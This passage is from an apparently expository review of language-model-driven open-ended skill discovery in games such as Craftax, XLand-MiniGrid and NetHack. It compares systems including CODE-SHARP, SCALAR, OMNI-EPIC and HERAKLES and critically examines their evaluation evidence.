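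Faulty success tests may explain the result for zombies. Bornemann and colleagues found that 9.6% of the admitted skills in Craftax-Classic had a wrong test, and all of these skills were for killing monsters. The tests counted a monster as killed whenever it disappeared, which also happens when the game removes monsters that are out of view.

In XLand-MiniGrid, the agent must bring objects together to make new ones, and the rules for combining them change with every episode. For example, the rule for making a red key may be any one of 18. A CODE-SHARP skill can include a condition for each possible rule and call the prerequisite that fits the current episode. OMNI's tasks are fixed sequences of states, which often do not match the current rule. CODE-SHARP's agent picked up the red key in 37.5% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for ELLM and 0.1% for OMNI. Across all achievements, it outperformed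 ELLM by a factor of 2.7 by the median and about 1.4 by the mean.

The source code for the AI2-THOR kitchen was too long for the language model's prompt, so CODE-SHARP and OMNI received only a description of the initial state. Before any of the runs, Bornemann and colleagues wrote the 98 achievements, which range from picking up an object to frying a sliced potato. OMNI's and ELLM's medians of 0% mean that their agents never succeeded at at least half of these achievements, though each agent succeeded on about a fifth of attempts overall.

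### The same skills written out in full

To test whether the links between skills mattered, Bornemann and colleagues had the language model rewrite every discovered skill as a flat program, which lists every step instead of calling other skills to meet its prerequisites. The flat program for mining stone, for example, has to include mining wood, placing a crafting table and making a wooden pickaxe. The original and flat versions of each skill had the same name and success test, and the same trained agent ran both, so any difference in the results comes from how the program guides the agent.

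With flat programs, the median success rate in Craftax-Classic fell from 94.8% to 38.9%, and the mean from 67.2% to 44.2%. In XLand-MiniGrid the median was 6.1% and the mean 22.8%, and in AI2-THOR they were 33.3% and 44.0%. Grouping the AI2-THOR achievements by the number of actions they require shows where the difference arises:

| Actions required | Achievements | CODE-SHARP | Flat programs |
|---|---|---|---|
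| 1 | 32 | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 37 | 48.5% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 23 | 34.2% | 13.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 6 | 4.9% | 0% |

The two kinds of program do equally well on a single action, as expected when there is hardly anything to link together. The relative gap between them grows with the length of the sequence, which is good evidence that the hierarchy itself helps.

Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that this result mixes two effects. A flat program cannot adapt at every step, so the agent may get stuck if it runs out of wood halfway through. The language model also made more mistakes when it had to list every step. Testing a flat program written by an expert would separate the two effects, because any remaining gap would come from the lack of adaptation.

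The agent had also trained with the linked programs before it ran the flat ones, so the ablation shows that links help an agent carry out skills it has already learned, but does not measure how much they help it learn. An agent trained on flat programs from the start might have learned less, as the five-step calculation suggests, or it might have adapted to them and done better than this one.

### Planning back from a goal

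*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also links skills through their prerequisites, but starts from a goal that a person supplies, such as collecting a diamond. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills, specifying what each one requires, produces and uses up. A planning algorithm then works out which skills lead to the goal and in what order, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each skill.

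For the diamond, the model proposed 12 skills, of which 8 passed checks for feasibility and novelty. It greatly overestimated the materials needed, planning for 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. SCALAR corrects such errors by showing the model the first successful attempts at each skill. It includes the whole attempt because the start and end alone can be misleading. An agent that sets out with too little iron may occasionally find more on the way, and its success would then make the smaller amount look sufficient.

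SCALAR's agent collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes in Craftax-Classic, compared with 67.3% without the corrections and 46.9% for the best standard method. The corrections mattered even more for eating a plant that the agent had grown. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the manual does not explain that the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime. The agent succeeded about 91% of the time with the corrections and never without them.

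CODE-SHARP's mutations address the same kind of error with less information. Their prompt contains the skill's code and earlier failed revisions but no record of what the agent did, so the model has to guess what went wrong. However, SCALAR follows its planned skills in a fixed order, whereas CODE-SHARP chooses the active skill again at every step. SCALAR's skills can also only use conditions from a fixed set, such as having a certain number of items or being near a table.

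The given goal makes SCALAR efficient but narrow. In the full version of Craftax, it reached the Gnomish Mines, two levels below the surface, in 9.1% of episodes, while none of the standard methods did. But it entered the first dungeon level only 58% of the time, compared with 77 to 97% for the standard methods. Agents trained with those methods earned rewards for every achievement, so they had practised fighting zombies and skeletons on the surface. SCALAR's agent had skipped this because entering the dungeon does not strictly require it. An agent without a given goal has more reason to learn such skills, although CODE-SHARP's poor results against zombies show that it may not learn them well.

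Bornemann and colleagues also tested whether skills discovered without a goal are useful once someone supplies one. They trained their Craftax-Classic agents for another 200 million steps on only the diamond-mining skills and their prerequisites. Success at collecting diamonds rose from 16% to 63%, after 300 million steps in total. They compared this with the 45% that SCALAR reached after a billion steps with the same type of neural network. SCALAR reached 88.2% with a simpler network without memory, so the comparison does not show that discovering skills first is a better way to learn to collect diamonds.

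## Whether discovery can continue without end

In Craftax-Classic, CODE-SHARP proposed skills for 25 rounds. More rounds would probably have produced a larger archive, but the number of skills is a poor measure of whether discovery is continuing. A system could keep adding "mine two stones", then "mine three stones" and so on without end, and gain nothing of interest.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, and the observer tries to predict later ones from those already seen. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error in predicting artefact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artefacts. The sequence is novel if, however much the observer has seen, a less predictable artefact is always still to come:

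$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence makes later artefacts easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the learnability condition is strict, and suggest a looser version in which the observer's prediction error may occasionally rise.

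The artefacts in a skill archive are its skills, in the order they were discovered. Suppose someone has read the first 20 skills of a Craftax archive, all of them about wood and stone. Novelty requires that some later skill, such as lighting up a dark cave, is harder to guess than the next few skills. Learnability requires that the cave skill is easier to guess after reading 50 skills, when torches have appeared, than after reading 20.

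The archive that counts stones is not novel, because anyone who spots the pattern can predict every later skill. Random combinations are not novel either. If a system pairs one of 20 verbs with one of 50 objects at random, the observer eventually learns that all 1,000 pairs are equally likely. If we measure error by the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, the error on every new skill is then $\log 1000\approx 6.9$, and reading more skills does not reduce it. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with a television that shows random noise.

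The definition accounts for what interests the observer through the choice of error measure, not through a separate term for interestingness. An observer who tries to predict exact wording would find far more new artefacts in LMA3's collection of goals than one who cares only about what the agent does.

### The observer and the time horizon

The same output can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and instructive, and an alien with far greater knowledge finds nothing new in them. Similarly, a newcomer to Craftax finds an archive from the game new and instructive, while someone who knows the source code by heart finds little new in it.

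The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it does so over any horizon. A finite set of skills rules out the infinite version, because one skill in the set is the most surprising to an observer with a given set of predictions, and no later skill can surpass it. Craftax has a finite, though enormous, number of possible states, so the number of skills that differ in their effects is finite too. For any fixed game, the question is therefore how long discovery can last.

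An open-ended system can also miss things. Hughes and colleagues point to programs that play Go at a superhuman level but lose to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. CODE-SHARP had a similar gap in Craftax-Classic, where it failed at "wake up".

### What makes discovery slow down

Discovery can stall because the agent cannot learn any more, because the environment allows no new skills, or because the language model no longer proposes new ones.

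AdA, an agent from 2023, was limited by both its capacity and its environment, since a larger network and a larger set of tasks each allowed it to handle a wider range of situations. It trained on tasks in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible variants. Hughes and colleagues estimate that novelty starts to level off after about one month of training.

One response to a limited environment is to create new environments along with the agents, an idea that predates the use of language models in this field. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) did this with obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. POET maintains a population of courses, each paired with a walker that trains on it. It makes altered copies of courses that their walkers handle well, discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and keeps the most novel.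 It also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker with a copy of another that does better there. These transfers let a walker reach a difficult course after training on others that may look unrelated. When the researchers applied the same training algorithm directly to courses from late in a run, it could not solve them.

POET still reached a limit. It described each course with a few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) counted the courses that were new, neither too easy nor too hard for any earlier walker, and eventually solved. For the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version generated terrain with small neural networks that could grow more complex over time. Its count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, or about 12 days on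 750 processor cores, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn, but they expect the count to level off eventually, when no new course remains that the walker could physically cross.

The limit on the language model's ideas is harder to locate. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, because that observer could eventually predict its output. No person could do this for a model trained on much of the internet, so for human observers the limit may be far off. The argument is also weaker when the prompt contains new information, as they acknowledge, because the model can recombine ideas in response, provided that something outside it checks whether the results are valid. In skill discovery, the archive supplies the new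 information and the agent's training provides the check.

A language model may start repeating ideas long before it has exhausted those it could generate, as GPT-5 did in the alchemy game. Skill-discovery systems therefore add variety from outside the model, as CODE-SHARP does with its list of categories. Bornemann and colleagues found that when CODE-SHARP has limited information about an environment, its performance also depends heavily on what the language model learned about that environment during training.

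### OMNI-EPIC and environments written in code

POET can change the terrain a walker crosses but cannot add a ball, a door or a different goal. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction by having a language model write both the environment and the reward as Python code. The system extends OMNI, which used a language model to choose interesting tasks within a given environment.

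OMNI-EPIC starts with an archive of three task descriptions and adds tasks in a cycle:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including failed ones. The language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be interesting and learnable.
2. The model writes the code for the task. The code sets up the world, updates it at every step, calculates the reward and decides when an episode ends. If the code does not run, the model receives the error message and has up to five attempts to fix it.
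3. In a separate call, the model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. A success test, which the model also writes, checks the trained agent. Solved tasks enter the archive. If the agent fails, the model revises the environment or the reward, and after a set number of failures the task enters the archive as failed.

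The separate novelty check is necessary because the first prompt contains only a small part of the archive, so the model may propose something that already exists elsewhere in it. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see if it is new.

In one training run, the agent learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the language model then proposed a bridge with both. The agent learned this too, starting from the policy for the moving segments. After the agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms no longer involved pushing objects across them. When an obstacle course proved too hard, the model wrote one with fewer obstacles.

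### How far OMNI-EPIC got

Training an agent on every task takes a lot of computation, so Faldor and colleagues ran their longest experiment, of 200 iterations, without any training and assumed that the agent solved every task. The proposals moved from the three initial task descriptions to kicking balls at moving targets, delivering objects, operating levers and crossing moving platforms. This tests whether the language model can keep proposing new tasks, but an agent might have failed to learn many of them, and its failures would have changed what the model proposed next.

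To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted how many squares of a grid the tasks occupied. OMNI-EPIC filled more squares than either a version without the archive or one without the requests and checks for interestingness. The first comparison suggests that a language model proposes less varied tasks when its prompt doesn't include its earlier proposals. Faldor and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but they ran each version only three times. With one result per run, an exact one-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.05.

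They also did five shorter runs in which agents did train. The agent was a simulated R2D2 robot with six actions, including turning and jumping. In the run the paper describes in detail, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the novelty check rejected one more task.

For these runs, Faldor and colleagues extended POET's measure of progress by counting a solved task only if a language model rated it interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC scored higher than the same two reduced versions, and its count rose throughout. This measure favours OMNI-EPIC, because one of the reduced versions is OMNI-EPIC without the language model that filters out uninteresting tasks. The runs were also too short to rule out a later plateau.

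In the only human evaluation, fifty participants judged whether agents had completed their tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting. Their judgments agreed with the automatic test 72.7% of the time. If the same rate applied to the run with 22 attempted tasks, people would dispute about six of the results. A wrongly accepted task affects more than the count, because later tasks build on it and later agents may start from its policy.

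Faldor and colleagues use the term "Darwin Completeness" for the ability to create any possible learning environment. Python can in principle express any environment that a computer can simulate, but OMNI-EPIC does not yet have this ability because its code must work within a single physics simulator. The researchers found no online matches for its environments, but could not rule out that some resemble ones in the language model's training data. They expect that a growing archive could lead the model beyond what people have written, but leave this to future research.

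OMNI-EPIC largely avoids the agent's capacity limit by training a separate specialist for each task. Each specialist has its own copy of the network, so learning a new task cannot make an old specialist forget anything. But no single agent can perform all the skills in the archive, and Faldor and colleagues give no evidence that a specialist can handle tasks other than its own.

### CODE-SHARP's hundred rounds

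CODE-SHARP trains one agent on all its skills in a fixed game, so it faces both of the limits that OMNI-EPIC reduces. Bornemann and colleagues tested how far it could go in the full version of Craftax, which adds eight levels to Craftax-Classic. They ran 100 rounds of proposals and 85 rounds of revisions, while the agent trained for two billion steps. A run took about three days and produced 90 skills on average, out of a possible 200 (two per proposal round).

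The skills began on the surface and gradually extended to the dungeon, the mines and the sewers. Some combined the game's rules in unexpected ways. In the dark mines, for example, one skill rewarded the agent for walking to the edge of a lit area. A later skill used this as a prerequisite and rewarded the agent for placing a torch there, which moved the edge further out. The agent explored the mines by alternating between the two skills, although neither explicitly rewarded exploration.

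Revisions produced about 20 improved skills per run. On average, they raised the success rate of these skills from 24.3% to 41.0%.

To test the whole archive, Bornemann and colleagues wrote four benchmark tasks with up to 11 milestones each. A language model acted as planner, writing programs that call the discovered skills in a suitable order, as in MaestroMotif. CODE-SHARP's agent received no training on these tasks. The main comparison was with an agent that trained on the game's own rewards for two billion steps, and then on each benchmark for another 100 million. The scores are geometric means of the success rates at the milestones, so a few very low rates pull a score down sharply:

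| Benchmark | CODE-SHARP with planner | Agent fine-tuned on true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting: make iron tools and armour | 66.5 | 58.1 |
| Dungeon: gather equipment, visit the dungeon and return | 87.4 | 77.1 |
| Navigation: descend to the sewers | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Mines: find a diamond in the mines | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| Average | 50.5 | 47.9 |

The averages are close enough to call a match. CODE-SHARP's scores also varied widely. Its 95% confidence interval for crafting, for example, runs from 48 to 80, which contains the fine-tuned agent's interval of 56 to 60. CODE-SHARP had a clearer lead on iron armour, the hardest crafting milestone, with a success rate of 34.9% against 12.2%.

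CODE-SHARP's agent matched an agent fine-tuned on the true rewards, which is impressive because it never received those rewards. But the planner gave it the order of the steps, which the fine-tuned agent had to learn. Planning alone does not explain the result, because the same programs scored only 14.1 when they called the flat versions of the skills.

The fine-tuned agent did better at navigation and in the mines, probably because the game itself rewards going deeper. In the navigation task, the agent must kill eight orcs and eight gnomes on the way to the sewers, then find an enchantment table there. CODE-SHARP's agent was already weak at fighting in Craftax-Classic.

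Bornemann and colleagues also prevented the agents' health from falling below a minimum, so that deaths would not end episodes early. They tested the other methods under the same rule, which keeps the comparison fair. But the scores do not show how well the agent would survive in the normal game, and an agent that fights badly may benefit more from the protection.

### Open-endedness or steady coverage

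The best evidence of continuing discovery comes from a test in which the planner could use only skills found up to a certain round. Its scores improved as it gained access to skills from later rounds. Crafting and dungeon scores rose early, while navigation and mines scores rose later. The later rounds were therefore adding useful skills instead of variations on earlier ones.

Bornemann and colleagues also report that the planner used increasingly complex skills. They define a skill's complexity as one plus the sum of the complexities of its prerequisites, so shared prerequisites count more than once. If skill A has no prerequisites, B requires A, C requires A and B, and D requires A, B and C, their complexities are 1, 2, 4 and 8, even if each skill adds only one new action. Rising complexity shows that new skills build on old ones, but it is a poor measure of how much new behaviour they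 contain.

CODE-SHARP discovered skills in the order of the game's progression, from the surface downwards. The game's designers had laid out this progression, and the language model could read it in the source code. We would expect this order from steady coverage of a large but finite space. The space was far from exhausted, since the benchmarks covered only the first four of nine levels. According to Bornemann and colleagues, no algorithm trained on Craftax is known to have gone further. The run therefore does not show what CODE-SHARP would do once little was left to discover in the game.

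For a newcomer to the game, the archive may well have been open-ended over the 100 rounds, but we can't be sure because the experiment did not measure what an observer could predict. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers can test this directly by asking people to predict a system's output. Here, people could read the first 30 or 60 skills and then guess which of several candidates came later. If the archive was open-ended, the later skills should be harder to guess than the next few, and people who had read 60 should guess better than those who had read 30. The test would also show whether people can still follow what the system is learning, which Hughes and colleagues consider necessary for overseeing it safely.

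### Compiling skills to keep harder goals within reach

Even with an endless supply of goals, an agent stalls if each new one takes longer to learn than the last. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning each mastered sequence of skills into a single skill.

HERAKLES trains two policies at the same time. The high-level policy is a language model, Mistral 7B, which takes a description of the situation and chooses a subgoal. The low-level policy is a network with about two million parameters, which takes the image and the subgoal and chooses individual actions. At first, the high-level policy mostly selects individual actions as well. To collect wood, for instance, it might choose to move several times and then chop.

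When this sequence succeeds, HERAKLES gives the low-level policy the complete list of actions as an example of how to collect wood. After enough training, the high-level policy can call "collect wood" as one step towards placing a table, which then becomes a step towards making a pickaxe. Carta and colleagues call this process compilation.

Suppose every goal requires three goals from the level below, so that a goal five levels up takes $3^5=243$ individual actions. An agent that has compiled the fourth level makes only three choices, however many levels lie beneath it. CODE-SHARP also reuses earlier skills, but its program works through the chain of prerequisites each time, which a compiled skill no longer needs to do.

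In HERAKLES, the high-level policy must not rely on skills that the low-level policy has not mastered, so another network estimates the probability that the low-level policy will succeed at each goal from the current state. HERAKLES offers the high-level policy each goal with roughly that probability. Once the low-level policy has had some training on a goal, HERAKLES offers that goal at least occasionally, even if the estimate is low. Otherwise the low-level policy would get no more practice at it and never improve.

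Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES on 17 goals in a version of Crafter without enemies, hunger or thirst. After 250,000 steps, it scored 39.1, again a geometric mean of success rates. BOSS, which chains skills learned from demonstrations, scored 27.6. A language model that chose every action itself scored 23.6, and a hierarchical agent whose subgoals were not expressed in language scored 7.8. The other three methods learned the easy goals faster than HERAKLES but then levelled off.

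HERAKLES made a wooden pickaxe less often than the language model that chose every action (47% of attempts compared with 75%). But it could transfer what it had learned to making a wooden sword, which requires the same preparation and was not among its training goals. It made the sword in 40% of attempts, compared with 33% for BOSS and 0% for the other two methods. It also collected four pieces of wood almost as reliably as one, while the success rates of the other methods fell sharply.

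HERAKLES uses MAGELLAN's estimates of learning progress to choose among 17 goals that were given in advance, so it does not discover skills. Carta and colleagues suggest combining it with a system that generates goals.

Compilation also has limits. In the experiments, the low-level policy had at most 64 steps to complete a subgoal. In the example with three subgoals per level, a goal three levels up takes 27 actions, which fits within this limit, but a goal four levels up takes 81. Longer skills would require a higher limit, and the low-level policy would have to learn longer sequences.

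The low-level network also has to hold a growing number of skills while its size stays fixed. To reduce forgetting, up to 20% of the data in each update comes from goals other than the one being trained. Without this mixture, the score fell by about a third. The agent therefore has to keep practising old skills while it learns new ones, and Carta and colleagues list the extra training this requires as a limitation.

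## How well the evidence shows that skills are meaningful

An agent can reliably perform a pointless skill, so a high success rate does not show that the skill is worth having. Researchers who call their agents' skills meaningful have supported the claim in four ways. They measure how much of the environment the skills reach, compare the skills with a human-written list of achievements, use the skills for later tasks, or ask people to judge them.

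### Four tests that pointless skills could pass

State coverage is higher when skills take the agent, or an object, to many different places. LGSD's evaluation, for example, counted one-centimetre squares of table. Skills can score well on this measure without being meaningful. In Craftax-Classic, whose map is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, an archive of 4,096 skills that each walk to a different square would cover the whole map, but the agent would never pick up a piece of wood. If the state included the player's inventory, this archive would no longer have full coverage, but an archive could still increase its coverage by having a separate skill for every possible number of saplings.

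Lists of achievements come closer to what people care about, and they supply most of the evidence for CODE-SHARP. Craftax-Classic comes with its own list of 22, and Bornemann and colleagues wrote lists for the other two environments. In XLand-MiniGrid, 18 of the 20 targets are to pick up a particular object, and the other two are to unlock a door. For the AI2-THOR kitchen, they included every object that the simulator lets an agent pick up, open, switch on or slice. They then added combinations that matched "typical kitchen use", such as putting perishable food in the fridge, but they alone decided what was typical. They checked each achievement with separate code, so a skill gained nothing from a faulty success test.

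Scoring against a list also leaves out any skill that is not on it. Only the skill whose name was closest to each achievement counted towards the score. An archive with one good skill for each of the 22 Craftax achievements and 978 pointless ones would therefore get a perfect score, though only 2.2% of it would be worth keeping. A useful but unlisted skill, such as placing a torch at the edge of a lit area, would not raise the score.

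The third test is whether a planner can use the skills for new tasks, which can expose gaps in an archive. In one of CODE-SHARP's benchmarks, the last step was to find an enchantment table in the sewers. One of the planner's programs called a skill for entering a new room on a different level, presumably because the archive had nothing closer. The agent found the table in 0.1% of episodes.

However, an archive with one skill for each controller button could also pass, because a good enough planner could combine the buttons into any behaviour. All the competence would then be in the planner. A low score can be just as misleading, because it may reflect poor training instead of poor skills. When Bornemann and colleagues removed three parts of their training method but kept the same archive, the average benchmark score fell from 50.6 to 13.5.

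Klissarov and colleagues chose MaestroMotif's five skills and also wrote the tasks that tested them. Two of the skills concern shops and altars, as do the tasks on interacting with the game's characters and objects. The results therefore show that the skills work for the purposes their designers had in mind, but not that they are useful more generally.

The most direct way to test whether skills are meaningful is to ask people. Hussonnois and colleagues do this during training, using human labels to define which behaviours are relevant. But people who rate one short clip at a time could approve many near-identical skills. Ratings based on skill names would be worse. "Kill zombie" sounds worthwhile to anyone who knows the game, but some of CODE-SHARP's monster-killing skills also counted monsters as killed when they had only disappeared from view.

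Human raters have mostly answered narrower questions than whether a skill is meaningful. FoG's raters judged which robot looked more twisted, and OMNI-EPIC's judged whether an agent had completed its task. Nobody rated the tasks in OMNI's experiments, and the researchers constructed the boring ones themselves.

### Discovering skills or remembering them

A language model could do well on a list of achievements because the list was in its training data. Crafter has been public since at least 2022, and the main model in CODE-SHARP's Craftax experiments, Qwen3-235B, dates from 2025. Crafter also resembles Minecraft, and players have documented NetHack in great detail. Bornemann and colleagues deleted every reference to the 22 achievements from the material they gave the model. Deleting these references could not remove what the model had learned in training, and the source code still had variables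 for items such as pickaxes and swords.

CODE-SHARP was also tested on Craftax-Classic without the source code. The language model, now Qwen3.5-27B, received only information about the environment's state and the entities in it. The mean success rate was 62.3%, compared with 73.3% when the same model had the code. The median hardly changed, at 96.8% and 96.3%. Even without the code, CODE-SHARP did far better than ELLM and OMNI, whose means were about 40%.

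A fall of 11 percentage points across 22 achievements equals losing about 2.4 of them completely. Bornemann and colleagues attribute the loss to achievements the agent never managed. Without the code, the language model wrote no working skills for making iron tools or mining diamonds, because it used Minecraft's recipes. An iron pickaxe takes three smelted ingots and two sticks in Minecraft, whereas in Craftax the player needs coal as well as iron and has to stand near both a crafting table and a furnace.

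This failure is the clearest evidence in the experiments that the language model was recalling Minecraft. What it recalled was good enough for wood and stone, where the two games are similar, but failed where they differ. CODE-SHARP had no good way to correct the mistake, because its language model receives no record of the agent's attempts.

The test does not show how much CODE-SHARP depends on recall when it has the code. It removed the rules but kept the names, which may be enough to suggest which tools are worth making. The opposite test would keep the rules and replace every name with a nonsense word. If the model still proposed the pickaxe before the stone, it would have worked out the order from the code.

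XLand-MiniGrid comes closer to this. The name "red pyramid" gives no hint of what the object is for, and because the rules change with every episode, no model could have memorized which one applies. CODE-SHARP did well there, but the language model could read all the possible rules in the source code, and most of the achievements only required picking something up. The result shows that CODE-SHARP can build skills from written rules without relying on knowledge of a famous game, but not that it can discover the rules itself or tell which outcomes matter.

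### What the audit of the judge measured

CODE-SHARP uses a language model as a judge to select new skills, and Bornemann and colleagues audited its decisions for novelty, correctness and feasibility. To check novelty, they searched for exact duplicates, meaning skills with the same success test, conditions and prerequisites. They found none in Craftax-Classic or XLand-MiniGrid, but 4.6% of the skills in the AI2-THOR kitchen were duplicates. The descriptions of these duplicates listed different prerequisites that were missing from the code, which may have misled the judge.

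This is a very lenient standard. "Mine stone" and "mine stone after drinking water" would count as different skills because their conditions differ. Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not measure near-duplicates and that the judge is still weak at detecting them. An archive of trivial variations, the problem OMNI was designed to solve, could therefore pass the audit with a duplicate rate of zero.

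To check correctness, they wrote a true success test for each skill by hand. They then ran the trained agent for at least 150 episodes per skill and compared how often this test and the one being checked reported success. The comparison revealed the faulty tests for killing monsters, but it could miss a fault that the agent had not yet triggered, such as accepting an unusual shortcut.

The audit of novelty and correctness also covered only skills that had entered the archive. The judge rejects at least eight of the ten proposals in each round, and the audit does not show how many of the rejected proposals were good. The results for feasibility were reasonably good, as the agent made progress on most of the skills the judge had selected. None of these measurements tested whether a person would want the skills.

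### Human knowledge in the set-up

Every method in these comparisons relies on some human input. ELLM needs hand-written captions, and the version of OMNI that Bornemann and colleagues tested needs a fixed format for describing tasks. CODE-SHARP reads the game's source code instead, which considerably reduces the work for its users. But that code is a complete description of the game's rules, with sensible variable names chosen by people, and a robot in a real kitchen would have no such description to use.

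CODE-SHARP's prompts give the model further guidance. The skills in the published archive fall into categories such as navigation, survival, resource gathering, crafting and fighting. These closely match the structure of Craftax's achievements, so a model that draws evenly from the categories will tend to cover the achievements. One prompt uses a wooden pickaxe, one of the 22 achievements, to show how to write a success test. Another gives "MineTwoWood" as an example of a skill that is not new, which directly steers the model away from the repetitive tasks that distracted agents in OMNI's experiments.

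CODE-SHARP's agent never placed a stone when asked to, even though it collected stone almost every time. The prompts forbid skills that consist of one basic action, and placing a stone takes only one, so this rule may have excluded an achievement on the list.

The published ablations change how the agent trains, how the programs link skills and whether the model receives the code, but they keep the categories and examples in the prompts. Running CODE-SHARP without the categories, or with categories written by someone who had never seen Craftax, would show how much of its apparent judgement comes from the prompts.

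### Older answers and few runs

In Craftax, CODE-SHARP was compared with ELLM, which asks a language model for suggestions at every step. Repeating those queries was too expensive, so Bornemann and colleagues reused a public file of stored answers from the original ELLM project, which had used Codex for its experiments in Crafter. CODE-SHARP used Qwen3-235B. If the file contains Codex's answers, the comparison reflects both a better method and several years of progress in language models.

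The paper is inconsistent on this point, because the appendix on source-code access gives Qwen3-235B as the model for both ELLM and OMNI. ELLM's agent made a wooden pickaxe in 73% of attempts in this paper, which fits Qwen3-235B better because Codex never suggested making one in the original experiments. But the agent could also have learned to make one by accident, so the result doesn't settle which model was used.

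Bornemann and colleagues spent nine days computing new answers for ELLM in XLand-MiniGrid. CODE-SHARP's lead over ELLM in mean success was 16 percentage points in that environment and 27 in Craftax. The lead may be smaller in XLand-MiniGrid partly because ELLM used a stronger model, but the environments also differ in many other ways. The comparison with OMNI is better controlled, because both methods used the same language model and had the source code in Craftax.

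The choice of language model also affects CODE-SHARP's results. Its mean in Craftax was 67.2% with Qwen3-235B and 73.3% with the newer and much smaller Qwen3.5-27B. This difference is modest compared with CODE-SHARP's lead over the other methods, but it is large enough to matter when comparing methods with similar scores.

Another concern is the small number of runs, although five are enough to establish the largest differences. CODE-SHARP's agent made iron pickaxes 94.7% of the time on average, so no run can have fallen below about 73%, while the other two methods averaged zero. Luck is not a plausible explanation for this difference. The figure for diamonds is much less certain. The average was 16%, but the best run reached 39%, so the other four averaged only about 10%.

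CODE-SHARP reports three runs in AI2-THOR, each with 16 test episodes per achievement, for a total of 48 episodes per achievement. The agent fried a sliced potato in eight of the 48 (16.7%). All eight successes could have come from a single run that succeeded half the time.

MaestroMotif's results and those from CODE-SHARP's long run each come from nine combinations of three training runs and three planning programs. If one training run goes unusually well, three of the nine results improve together, so the nine results give less information about training than nine separate training runs would.

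### Language models that play the game themselves

All of these systems train a separate agent because language models used to play badly. *BALROG* (2024) tests language models on games in which they choose the actions themselves. The best of the early models, o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress in the *NetHack Learning Environment*, according to the benchmark's page. GPT-4o did better in Crafter, scoring 33%, according to The Decoder.

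Bornemann and colleagues included a similar baseline in Craftax, a language model that alternated between written reasoning and actions. It had access to the source code but scored only 6.7 on the four benchmarks, compared with CODE-SHARP's 50.5. Despite its low score, in nine attempts at the crafting benchmark the model made a wooden pickaxe every time and an iron pickaxe three times. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on that benchmark alone never made an iron pickaxe.

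Current models are considerably better at NetHack. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published episode on the BALROG leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.6%. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would win the game. The paper's own system gives a coding agent a complete log of its past observations and actions, which the agent can search by writing programs. With GPT-5.6, the system's best first episode scored 25.7%. These are best results, so they are not directly comparable with o1-preview's average, but they are far above the best individual runs of 2024, which ended around the third dungeon level.

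Fox and colleagues also let the agent play the same dungeon five times and keep its log between games. The best score in each series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for an agent without the log. Counting only the best of five attempts raises the scores of both agents equally, so the log evidently helped the model learn from earlier games. However, it may have partly learned the layout of that dungeon, which would not help in another.

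Skills remain useful even as models improve. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls et al., 2026), 14 language models played NetHack both with basic commands and with 78 hand-written Python skills, such as exploring or fighting. The skills raised average progress from 0.69% to 1.98%. They also cut the cost of an episode from $4.35 to $0.59, because one decision by the model could cover many steps. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of episodes with the skills and in 3% without them.

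With these skills, GPT-5 also reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of episodes, about the same as MaestroMotif's 46%. The experiments had different set-ups, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that a library of programs can replace trained skills in a game where code can read the map. Someone has to write that library, and the models sometimes needed basic commands when the library had no suitable skill. In one game, the agent had to drop its gold to satisfy a guard, and none of the skills could do that.

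The main reasons to train a separate agent are now speed and cost. NetHack is turn-based, so a model has time to think between moves, but a walking robot has to keep adjusting its balance. *LiveCraft* (2026) tests frontier models in a version of Minecraft that keeps running while they reason, with only images and basic actions, and treats their ability to complete long tasks there as an open question. A small trained network can act many times per second and costs almost nothing per step. It also makes sense for behaviours that are hard to program, such as balancing, and for skills that an agent will use millions of times. For a few games of NetHack, a current language model with a good set of programs may be enough.

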